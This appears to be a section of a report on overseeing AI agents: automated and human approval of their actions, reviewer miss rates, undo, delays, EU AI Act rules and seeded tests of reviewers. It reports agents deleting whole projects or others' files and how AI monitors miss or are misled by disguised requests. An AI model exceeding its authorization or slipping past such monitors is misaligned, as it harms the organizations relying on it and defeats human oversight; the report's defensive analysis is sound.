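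### Results from real use and newer tests

Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. An AI model graded the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The gap persisted at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

This is encouraging, but users chose their own settings, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose each setting had 10,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 with automated review. About six sessions with manual approval and seven with automated review would then be harmful, so automated review would look slightly worse. A fair comparison would assign users or sessions to the two settings at random and count harm in all of them.

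Some newer tests show improvement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave its reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

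The results depend heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent stress test called AmPermBench, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They found that Claude Code's automated review let through most of the unauthorized actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous. They do not consider this result comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

There is less evidence from outside coding. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had five AI models supervise agents in a simulated retailer's back office. Before each refund, cancellation, email or other irreversible action, the supervisor could allow it or replace it with another, but could intervene only once per run. In 62 runs that were heading for failure, the supervisors intervened almost every time and raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. They also intervened in one to eight of 25 runs that were going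 well, with little effect on the outcome.

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the five models, was among the best at finding the decisive mistake after a failed run but prevented the fewest failures during live runs. Skill at explaining past incidents may not carry over to preventing new ones, so an organization choosing an automated reviewer should test it on actions that have not yet run.

### Mistakes that the agent and the reviewer share

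If the agent and the reviewer lack the same information, they can make the same mistake. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on AmPermBench's ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete another person's files, and the reviewer approves.

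The three reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorized actions. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands. The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests. On the same actions, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer harmless actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in place, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. The rules came from the test's answer key, so rules written by an ordinary user would probably help less. Still, stating whose files an agent may delete takes little effort and helps both the agent and the reviewer.

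Using a stronger model as the reviewer helped less. It did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the actions that needed a closer look. The software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Hiding the results of earlier commands from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, can also remove information the reviewer needs. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. The models that Yang and colleagues tested missed 60% of unauthorized cancellations when they were given the rules but not the earlier results, and 4% when they could see those results. An organization could get some of the benefits of both hiding and showing results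 by having its own software look up the owner and give the reviewer only that fact.

Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell from a command what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary files but does whatever the project's build file specifies, and that could include deleting the source code. For each command, their system saves a copy of the sandbox's state, runs the command in the sandbox, and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer blocks the command, the system restores the copy.

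They tested it on pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where only one command in each pair did hidden damage. Without the report of effects, their reviewer blocked 62% of the harmless commands. With the report, it blocked 1% of the harmless commands and 84% of the harmful ones. Restoring a saved copy works well for deleted files but cannot recall an email or a payment, so the sandbox has to stop anything from leaving it during the trial run.

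Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one would expect from their individual error rates, because they tend to fail on the same cases. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents were both wrong in 13.4% of cases, about 3.5 times as often as if their errors had been independent.

Suppose one reviewer misses 17 of 100 harmful actions. Adding a second, independent reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce the number missed to about three. But if ten of the 17 would fool every reviewer built on the same model, adding more of those reviewers could never reduce the number below ten. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that one different reviewer can help more than any number of similar ones. Choosing a model from another developer only partly solves the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026)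 found that mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot.

Giving the reviewers different evidence may help more. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. If three AI reviewers read the same invoice email, a convincing forgery can fool all of them. Either software or a person could expose the forgery by checking the account number against the company's own supplier records.

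### Actions with high stakes

Both companies warn against relying on automated review alone. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, and says that people who already check every action carefully may be worse off if they switch to its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers found ways to mislead it. They add that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

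An organization can require both the automated reviewer and a person to approve the riskiest actions. In the earlier example of an agent that pays invoices, a change to a supplier's bank details had an expected loss of $150. If the automated reviewer stops 83% of the harmful changes, the remaining expected loss is about $25.50 per change. A $2.30 human review would break even if it caught 9% of the harmful changes that the automated reviewer missed, and a $12.80 review would break even if it caught half.

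A person who reads the same request as the automated reviewer may not catch even 9% of the remaining harmful changes. Calling the supplier on a number the company already has would provide new evidence. If the call took ten minutes and cost $15, it would have to catch 59% of those changes to justify its cost. That seems achievable when most of them involve a false account number that the real supplier would not recognize.

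## Choosing between review, delay, undo and prohibition

Review reduces the number of harmful actions that go through. An organization can also reduce the loss from each one, or stop the agent from taking that type of action at all, and these alternatives are often cheaper. For each group of actions, it can work through five steps in order:

1. Remove the permission if the agent does not need it.
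2. Make the action recoverable if that is cheap.
3. Delay the action if time is likely to reveal mistakes.
4. Require review if the remaining expected loss is large enough for review to pay.
5. Otherwise, let the action run and audit a sample afterwards.

Review comes fourth because the earlier steps reduce the loss that a review could prevent. A company that starts with review may pay reviewers to prevent losses that a backup would have made trivial.

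AWS sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions go ahead while the operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. Requiring approval for every irreversible action is a cautious default, but it isn't always worthwhile, as with the customer emails in the earlier example of an agent that pays invoices.

### Removing a permission

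A permission is worth keeping only if the agent's use of it is worth more, on average, than the cost of the safeguards plus the losses they don't prevent. The invoice agent's permission to delete accounting records fails this test because its job never requires a deletion. If old records need deleting, an employee can do it in half an hour for $45.

Prohibiting too many actions can backfire, because people switch off protections that get in their way. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A temporary permission covering only the folder with the duplicates would have let the agent remove them while putting much less at risk.

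### Making the action recoverable

Suppose that in the running example, the software saves a copy before each action. Each copy costs $0.20 and cuts the loss from a harmful action from $20,000 to $1,000, the cost of restoring everything. With one harmful action in 1,000, the expected loss per action falls from $20 to $1.

| Safeguard | Cost per action | Remaining expected loss | Net gain per action |
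|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a 13.6% catch rate | $2.30 | $17.28 | $0.42 |
| Review with a 100% catch rate | $2.30 | $0 | $17.70 |
| Recoverable copy | $0.20 | $1.00 | $18.80 |
| Recoverable copy and review with a 100% catch rate | $2.50 | $0 | $17.50 |

The copy reduces expected loss by $19 per action, and even after its own cost it is a better deal than a perfect reviewer. Once the copy exists, review is no longer worthwhile, because it would cost $2.30 to prevent a $1 loss.

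This assumes that someone notices the damage before the copy expires. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users became aware of the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and the rest had not noticed at all. How long the organization keeps the copy (the retention period) should therefore depend on how long people usually take to notice damage. Suppose people notice 90% of harmful deletions within two days and 99% within 30 days. The remaining expected loss is $2.90 per action with a two-day retention period and $1.19 with a 30-day one, so keeping the copy for the extra 28 days is worth up to $1.71 per action.

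Holding changes back until someone accepts them also makes them recoverable. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that works this way. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, but the real files stay as they were until the user commits the changes, which the agent cannot do itself. YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed, so the agent can restore an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Agents found and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

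Agents are much less reliable at repairing mistakes without this kind of support. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) recreated 129 situations in which an agent had just made a mistake, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had AI models continue from there. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% with instructions for the repair. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, and some of these left a duplicate payment.

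These measures are strict because, to recover fully, an agent had to finish the task as well as repair the damage, and in the customer-service tasks it also had to tell the user about the error. Ten of the 12 models had open weights, and the strongest agents may do better. With repair instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered in 13 of the 18 customer-service cases that had a known fix. Even so, an organization should build undo into its software rather than rely on the agent to repair the damage it causes.

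### Where undo fails

Restoring a saved copy cannot unsend an email, and other effects can be just as permanent. Dokme and colleagues showed that 15 of the 129 errors they studied were impossible to fix with the tools available. In every case where they could pinpoint when the error became impossible to fix, it was when the agent took the mistaken action, so an agent that noticed immediately would still have been too late.

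Disclosing data is also hard to undo. Leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, made up 17% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack that Zhong and colleagues analyzed. A company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot take back data that someone has already used the password to copy. YoloFS therefore asks the user before it lets an agent read sensitive files, even though it lets the agent make changes freely.

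Undo also fails if the agent can delete the copy, as it did at PocketOS. Git, the most common version-control program, keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. Git also doesn't save files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. If the agent destroys the copy in one harmful case out of ten, the remaining expected loss in the running example rises from $1.00 to $2.90 per action. The copy should be stored where none of the agent's credentials give it access.

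Restoring a backup can cause damage. If a company returns its whole order database to last night's version to undo an agent's mistake, it also loses today's legitimate orders. Keeping a backup can defeat the purpose of the action. A customer who asks a company to erase their personal data may not want it to keep a backup for another month.

### Limiting the size of a mistake

If an action can't be undone, the organization may still be able to carry it out in stages. Suppose an agent wants to email 5,000 customers, and a mistake in the message would cost $4 per customer, or $20,000. The software could send the message to 50 customers first and wait an hour for complaints. If complaints reveal 80% of mistakes, those mistakes cost $200 each and the others still cost $20,000. The average loss per mistake falls from $20,000 to $4,160, without anyone reviewing the message beforehand.

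A staged rollout like this works when a mistake affects everyone in much the same way and shows up quickly. It would not help much if the error affected only the ten customers with unusual contracts, because the first 50 would probably include none of them.

A spending cap limits how much an agent can pay out in a given period without a person's approval. It is most useful against repeated mistakes. In an earlier example, an agent cost a firm 90% of its capital by making the same $20,000 mistake 18 times. If the mistakes were overpayments, a $40,000 cap on total daily payments would have stopped the agent after two, as long as someone investigated before the cap reset the next day. The cap has to apply to the total because an agent could make many payments that are each under an individual limit. If the agent's normal payments exceed $40,000 a day, the firm could cap only payments to new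 accounts.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be valuable even if nobody reviews the action in the meantime. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old data, which would save $100 in storage. There is a 5% chance that the company will need the data, which would then be worth $10,000. The company can find out by waiting a week, which costs $10.

| Choice | If the data is useless (95%) | If the company needs it (5%) | Expected value |
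|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +$100 | −$9,900 | −$400 |
| Never delete | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a week, then decide | +$90 | −$10 | +$85 |

A company that compared only the first two choices would keep the data forever. Waiting is better than either because the company can then delete the data in the 95% of cases where that is safe.

The economic theory behind this comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a piece of land when development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. An analyst who puts average future benefits into the calculation, as Fisher admits having done, treats the decision as if nobody will learn anything before the second period.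 Applied to the deletion, Fisher's formula for what this leaves out is:

**value of waiting = E[max(delete, keep)] − max(E[delete], E[keep])**

E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term, $95, is the average result if the company learns whether it needs the data and then makes the better choice. The second, $0, is the best average result if it chooses without learning this. Waiting is therefore worth up to $95, and here it costs $10.

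The value of waiting, before subtracting the cost of the delay, is never negative because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, so a large company that can easily absorb a $10,000 loss should wait too.

Delay has no value if the company learns nothing while it waits. The OECD's conditions for the argument include uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whatever the decision-maker did. That may be true of the future value of a wilderness, but a week's delay may reveal nothing about data that the accountants open only once a year.

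In the example, the week's wait may reveal only some of the cases in which the company needs the data. If the company deletes the data when nothing turns up, waiting is better than never deleting only if the wait reveals at least 83% of those cases. The company can find more of them by hiding the data for the week, so that anyone who needs it finds it missing and complains. This might cause some disruption, but the company can restore the data at once.

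### Applying the steps to the invoice agent

The table applies the five steps to the groups of actions from the earlier invoice example.

| Group | Expected loss per action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting accounting records | $5,000 | Remove the permission |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | $150 | Hold the first payment, then review |
| Paying an established supplier | $1 | Run within a daily cap and audit a sample |
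| Emailing one customer | $0.20 | Run and audit a sample |

A change to a supplier's bank details is easy to reverse. The harm comes with the first payment to the wrong account, so the software can accept the change, hold that payment for three days and notify the supplier at its old address. Suppose this costs $5 and exposes 60% of the harmful changes. The expected loss falls from $150 to $60, and a $2.30 review of the rest breaks even if it catches about 4% of the remaining harmful changes. A $12.80 review would need to catch 21%, so it is no longer an obvious choice.

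Holding each email for ten minutes would be just as easy, but it would probably achieve nothing, because nobody is likely to discover a mistake in that time.

### Approving actions, plans, batches or rules

If review is worth its cost, the organization still has to choose what people will approve. The table compares four options for a task with 50 irreversible actions.

| What the person approves | Number of reviews | What the reviewer may not see |
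|---|---|---|
| Each action | 50 | How the steps combine |
| The plan | 1, before work starts | The exact commands, and anything the agent decides later |
| The finished batch | 1, before the changes take effect | What the agent read or sent along the way |
| Rules set in advance | None after setup | The circumstances of each action |

In the running example, the expected loss from all 50 actions is $1,000. Reviewing every action costs about $115 and, at a catch rate of 13.6%, leaves a net gain of $21. A five-minute review of the plan costs $7.50, or $11.40 if the reviewer rejects 39% of plans, as Claude Code users do, and each rejection costs $10. At $11.40, the plan review needs to prevent only a little over 3% of the expected loss to match that $21 net gain.

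Reviewing a plan is also a good way to catch a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. Luo and Ding argue that early oversight quickly narrows what the agent might produce. But the PocketOS deletion would not have been in any plan, since the agent decided on it after running into a credential problem. Plan approval therefore works best if the software also stops the agent when it tries to do anything irreversible that was not in the plan.

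With batch approval, the reviewer can see the actual results. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a script whose effects can't be seen from its command. YoloFS's list of pending changes shows that the script added an attacker's key to the file that controls who can log in, and deleted a security log. The list shows only the net changes to files, so a password the agent sent to an outside server would not appear. A batch can also be too long to read. A reviewer who spends five minutes on 300 payments has one second for each, and would do better to look first at the total and at any payments to new accounts.

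Rules require the least human effort per action, but people have to write them without knowing the situations they will apply to. In the study described earlier, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who approved each one. A rule may also cover much more than the person realizes. Zhong and colleagues show an approval request from Codex for a command that replaces one word in one file. The request includes an option to never be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the agent has access to.

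YoloFS attaches rules to files and asks the user about them as agents request access. If an agent tries to read a private login key, the user can refuse and tell the software not to ask again. The user thus makes the rule in response to a real request, and it applies to that file whatever command the agent uses.

### Where the calculation does not decide

Sometimes the inputs are too uncertain to determine whether review is worthwhile. After 1,000 harmless actions, the harmful-action rate in the running example could plausibly be 3 in 1,000 or 3 in 10,000. With a catch rate of 13.6%, review gains about $5.86 per action at the higher rate and loses about $1.48 at the lower one. If both rates seem equally likely, the organization should review for now, because wrongly skipping review costs about four times as much as wrongly requiring it. The reviews will also help it estimate the rate.

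Other losses are hard to express in money. A company can estimate what it would cost to lose an order database, but unfairly refusing someone a job or a welfare payment has no market price. Any figure the company chooses for L is a judgment about what it owes that person, and the formula cannot be used to check that judgment. It then makes more sense to first decide how much harm is acceptable and then find the cheapest safeguard that keeps the harm below that level. If no safeguard does, the agent should not have permission to take the action.

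### What the EU AI Act requires

The law may also require human oversight regardless of the calculation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems classified as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

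Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. Its most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border-control uses.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. If they have reason to believe a system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

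Most of the agents discussed so far, such as one that clears out storage for a booking company, would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and controlling safety in transport. An agent that rejects job applicants would therefore probably count.

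The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the law, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

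One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Complying with Article 14 may not make review effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A provider can warn reviewers about the bias, but the organization using the system decides how many requests each reviewer handles.

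### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can reduce scrutiny of an algorithm without fixing its flaws when people cannot oversee it as intended. Many policies allow a government to use an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees its decisions. An agency could therefore adopt a flawed system because an official signs off on each decision, even if the official rarely notices a mistake.

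The break-even formula does not capture this problem because it compares a reviewed agent with the same agent running unreviewed. Green worries that without the promise of oversight, the agency might not have used the system at all. In the running example, an action must be worth more than $20 to justify running it without review. A reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate lowers that threshold only to $19.58. If a manager allows an action worth $5 because "a person checks everything", the organization loses an average of $14.58 each time.

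Defenders of required oversight can reply that, besides catching mistakes, it keeps a person answerable for the decision and gives that person authority to contest the system's recommendations. Under Article 26, organizations must also tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or assist in decisions about them, which makes it easier to object. Someone refused a loan may know facts that neither the system nor the reviewer had, so an appeal can reveal mistakes that the review missed.

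The reply is more convincing for a refused loan than for a deleted database, because a bank can reverse a refusal on appeal, but an appeal cannot recover lost records or a settled payment. It is also unfair to hold a reviewer answerable for a mistake they had ten seconds to find. The manager who chose the system and set the workload should be answerable as well. If an organization cannot give reviewers the time and authority to stop harmful actions, it should assume nobody is reviewing the agent's actions when it decides whether to allow them.

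## Testing reviewers and deciding when to loosen review

Kovrr suggests two ways to measure it. An organization can leave a sample of actions unreviewed and check the outcomes later, or plant known errors among the real requests. The first is expensive when actions are irreversible. In the running example, about 20,000 actions would have to run unreviewed to produce 20 harmful ones, at a cost of $400,000. Planting errors avoids that risk, as long as the planted requests cannot run.

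### How to run a seeded test

A seeded test is a known harmful request that the approval software places among real ones without carrying it out. An organization can run one as follows:

1. **Choose harmful requests the agent could plausibly make.** Reid and colleagues suggest invented failures and replays of past near misses. For a past case, an expert should first decide the right answer with plenty of time. Some tests should be hard, such as a payment to an account number with one wrong digit.
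2. **Make sure the request cannot run.** The approval software should create it with no working command behind it, so that clicking "approve" only writes a log entry.
3. **Place tests rarely and at random.** Some should come late in a long session, since Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands there.
4. **Record the decision and the time taken.** The log should also show how many requests the reviewer had already handled that day. Tests must stay out of the figures used to estimate the harmful-action rate.
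5. **Tell the reviewer right after the decision that it was a test.** Otherwise they may start shutting systems down to stop an attack that isn't happening. If the test replaced a real request, the reviewer must then judge the real one.

Staff should know that tests occur, but not when. They should treat every suspicious request as real, because someone who assumes it is a test may ignore an actual attack.

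### How many tests are enough

We learn very little about a reviewer from ten tests. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for a reviewer who stops 20% of the planted requests, and the value of one review at each end of that interval in the running example.

| Tests | Stopped | Plausible catch rate | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.5% to 56% | −$1.80 to +$8.80 |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% | +$0.20 to +$3.50 |
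| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% | +$1.20 to +$2.20 |

After ten tests, the organization doesn't know whether the review pays for itself. After 100, it can be fairly confident that it does, because the whole interval is above the break-even catch rate of 11.5%. If the reviewer had stopped only five of 100, the interval would be 1.6% to 11.3%. That is just below the break-even rate, so the organization could conclude that the review loses money.

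Ten tests are too few to judge a reviewer fairly, because a reviewer with a true catch rate of 13.6% has a 23% chance of missing all ten.

If a reviewer handles 50 requests a day and one in 100 is a test, the reviewer will take 200 working days to complete 100 tests. A team of ten would complete 100 tests in 20 days. Those results are enough to estimate the team's average performance, but not to identify its weakest member.

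### Results from airport screening

Airports have long used seeded tests. Their screening machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that the tests measured their performance.

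The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found the item in 79% of these 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who did better on the planted images were also more likely to find the real items, so the planted images were a useful measure. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. An organization should likewise expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of real harmful actions than of seeded ones, unless its tests are as hard as the real cases.

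Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has a reliability of:

**k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)**

About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. By the formula, 200 tests would give 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a screener's score has consequences such as compulsory retraining.

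By the last half-year of the study, reaching 0.7 took 189 tests, because scores had risen and varied less between screeners. The screeners may have improved or begun to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones when the average score nears 90%.

Planted images can also be easier to catch because they look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners search 600 of these images with and without the planted item. In about one image in six, the item sat at an unnatural angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%. The effect was small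 there, but it could be much larger at an approval gate if a planted request has nothing to do with the agent's current task.

A reviewer may also achieve a high catch rate by rejecting too many actions. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that 333 screeners had alarm rates ranging from 0% to 19% on bags without a planted item. A few of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items. If a reviewer in the running example wrongly rejected 19% of harmless actions instead of 3%, the cost of each review would rise from $2.30 to $3.90 and the break-even catch rate would rise to 19.5%. An organization should therefore consider the catch rate alongside the wrongful-rejection rate.

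### Whether tests change how people review

If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the organization adds one harmful test request per 100 real ones, about ten of every 11 harmful requests a reviewer sees are tests. Seeing harmful requests more often will probably make reviewers more willing to reject and help them catch a larger share of the harmful ones.

That is partly why airports run these tests, and the benefit lasts as long as the tests do. But an organization that tests heavily for a month and then stops cannot assume that the measured catch rate still applies. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without tests, so their study does not show how large the benefit is. An organization could estimate it by giving some reviewers one test per 50 requests and others one per 500, although the second group would take a long time to complete enough tests.

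Reviewers who are more willing to reject actions also wrongly reject more of them. If the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 3% to 5% in the running example, each review would cost $0.20 more.

Tests cost little to review. If each takes one minute, one test per 100 requests adds about 1.5 cents per real request. Writing the tests costs more. If a realistic test takes 20 minutes to prepare, it costs $30, or $3 per use if ten reviewers each see it once.

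The extra volume matters mainly when reviewers have almost no spare time. In the earlier example of three reviewers who receive 175 requests an hour, adding three tests an hour would raise the average wait from 11 minutes to 29. A team like that should reduce its workload before it starts testing.

### Other measures and how they can mislead

Other measures are useful between tests, but none of them can replace the catch rate.

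| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Whether the reviewer had time to read the request | A long time may mean that the reviewer was away from the screen |
| Rejections later judged right or wrong | How often the reviewer blocks useful work | It leaves out the harmful actions that the reviewer approved |
| Age of the oldest request | Whether reviewers are falling behind | Approving everything makes it look excellent |
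| Harm found afterwards | Actual losses | Harm is rare, and some of it stays hidden |

Kovrr treats a rejection rate near zero combined with very short review times as a sign that reviewers catch little. This is reasonable if the requests are too long to read in that time. But a careful reviewer could produce the same numbers if the requests are short and the agent is reliable.

A month without losses is very weak evidence that the reviewer is effective. If the agent in the running example takes 1,000 actions a month, a reviewer who approves everything has a 37% chance of a month without losses, and one who catches 13.6% of harmful actions has a 42% chance.

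Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a completed task and where someone could have intervened. This exercise can reveal that reviewers don't understand the agent's work, even if they reject the right requests in simple tests.

### How many clean audits justify dropping review

The other reason to stop reviewing is that the agent has become reliable enough. To establish this, someone has to audit a random sample of its proposed actions, including those that reviewers rejected. If n audits find no harm, the highest plausible harmful-action rate is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

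**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

This is the 95% upper limit on p. *Counting the Bandages* applies the rule to its example, in which checking is no longer worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%. A person would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors before they could stop checking.

In the running example, review stops paying for itself when p × d × $20,000 falls below its $2.30 cost, so the threshold depends on how good the reviewer is.

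| Catch rate | Review stops paying below | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23% | 1,300 |
| 13.6% | 0.085% | 3,500 |
| 50% | 0.023% | 13,000 |
| 100% | 0.0115% | 26,000 |

An organization needs less evidence to drop a poor review than a good one, because it loses less by dropping it. It should first consider whether a clearer display or a lighter workload would make the review worth keeping.

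The 95% standard, which requires about 3,500 clean audits, is cautious. Laplace's rule, which gives a best estimate of p instead of an upper limit, would put p below 0.085% after about 1,200. If an audit takes five minutes and costs $7.50, the additional 2,300 or so cost about $17,500, slightly less than one harmful action. All 3,500 cost about $26,000, and dropping a $2.30 review saves that much only if the agent takes more than 11,000 further actions. For a rarely used agent, it may be cheaper to keep reviewing.

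Even a sufficiently safe agent can fail this test. An agent whose true harmful-action rate is half the threshold has only a 22% chance of completing all 3,500 audits without a harmful action. If the audits find one harmful action, the upper limit becomes about 4.7 ÷ n, so the organization needs about 5,600 audits in total, with no further harmful actions. For an agent exactly at the threshold, allowing this second attempt raises the chance of wrongly dropping review from 5% to nearly 8%.

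The calculation also assumes that an audit finds every harmful action. If it finds only a share s of them, the upper limit is 3 ÷ (n × s). Ordinary approvals therefore make poor audits. If reviewers with a 13.6% catch rate approve 3,500 actions and reject none as harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, seven times the threshold. Auditors need more time than reviewers, independent records of what each action did, and seeded tests of their own.

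Finally, the agent, its tools and its tasks have to stay the same until the record is complete. An agent that takes 1,000 relevant actions a month needs three and a half months to produce 3,500. If its owner replaces the underlying model every two months, the record will never be complete. The owner could speed this up by giving the new model past tasks and auditing the actions it proposes, without carrying them out.

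### Utah's prescribing pilot

A medical pilot in Utah loosens review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the state's agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

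The table shows what a clean record would establish at the end of each of the first two stages, assuming that each patient gets one prescription and that physicians find every serious error.

| Clean cases | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of seeing no error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

A run of 100 clean cases can rule out a common problem but not a rare one. That may be enough for acne treatment, because the AI can choose only from pre-approved topical medicines and a patient can usually stop using a cream that causes irritation. If a physician's check cost $10 and caught every error, dropping it at an error rate of 0.6% would make sense as long as the average error cost less than about $1,700. The same 500 cases would not justify letting an agent change suppliers' bank details without review.

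Each kind of decision also needs its own set number of clean cases. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, originally loosened review after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, a clean record would have ruled out only error rates above 11% in any one group. With 250 in each group, it would rule out rates above 1.2%.

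The office says that pilots advance based on evidence, not on a schedule. To advance, an AI typically has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check its work. But physicians who see the AI's choice first may just accept it, so agreement would be better evidence if they wrote some prescriptions before seeing that choice.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which the consumer group sent before the acne pilot's approval, objects that designs like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The concern is fair because sampling finds problems slowly. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary of the Doctronic pilot, reports that physicians check about 10% of renewals after the first stage. If such a system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and its error rate rose to 1%, ten patients a month would get a wrong prescription,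 and the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. Continuous review would do better only if the physicians noticed the errors.

The biggest step in loosening review of irreversible actions is moving from approving them beforehand to checking them afterwards, because checking afterwards cannot prevent the first loss. An organization can make this step safer by starting with small amounts, such as payments under $500.

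### When to restore full review

The organization should decide in advance what will bring full review back, because people may be reluctant to slow the agent down once they rely on it. Reasonable triggers are:

- Someone finds a serious harmful action.
- The agent gets a new model, new tools or wider permissions.
- The agent starts a new kind of task or handles much larger amounts.
- Auditors fall behind or start missing seeded errors.

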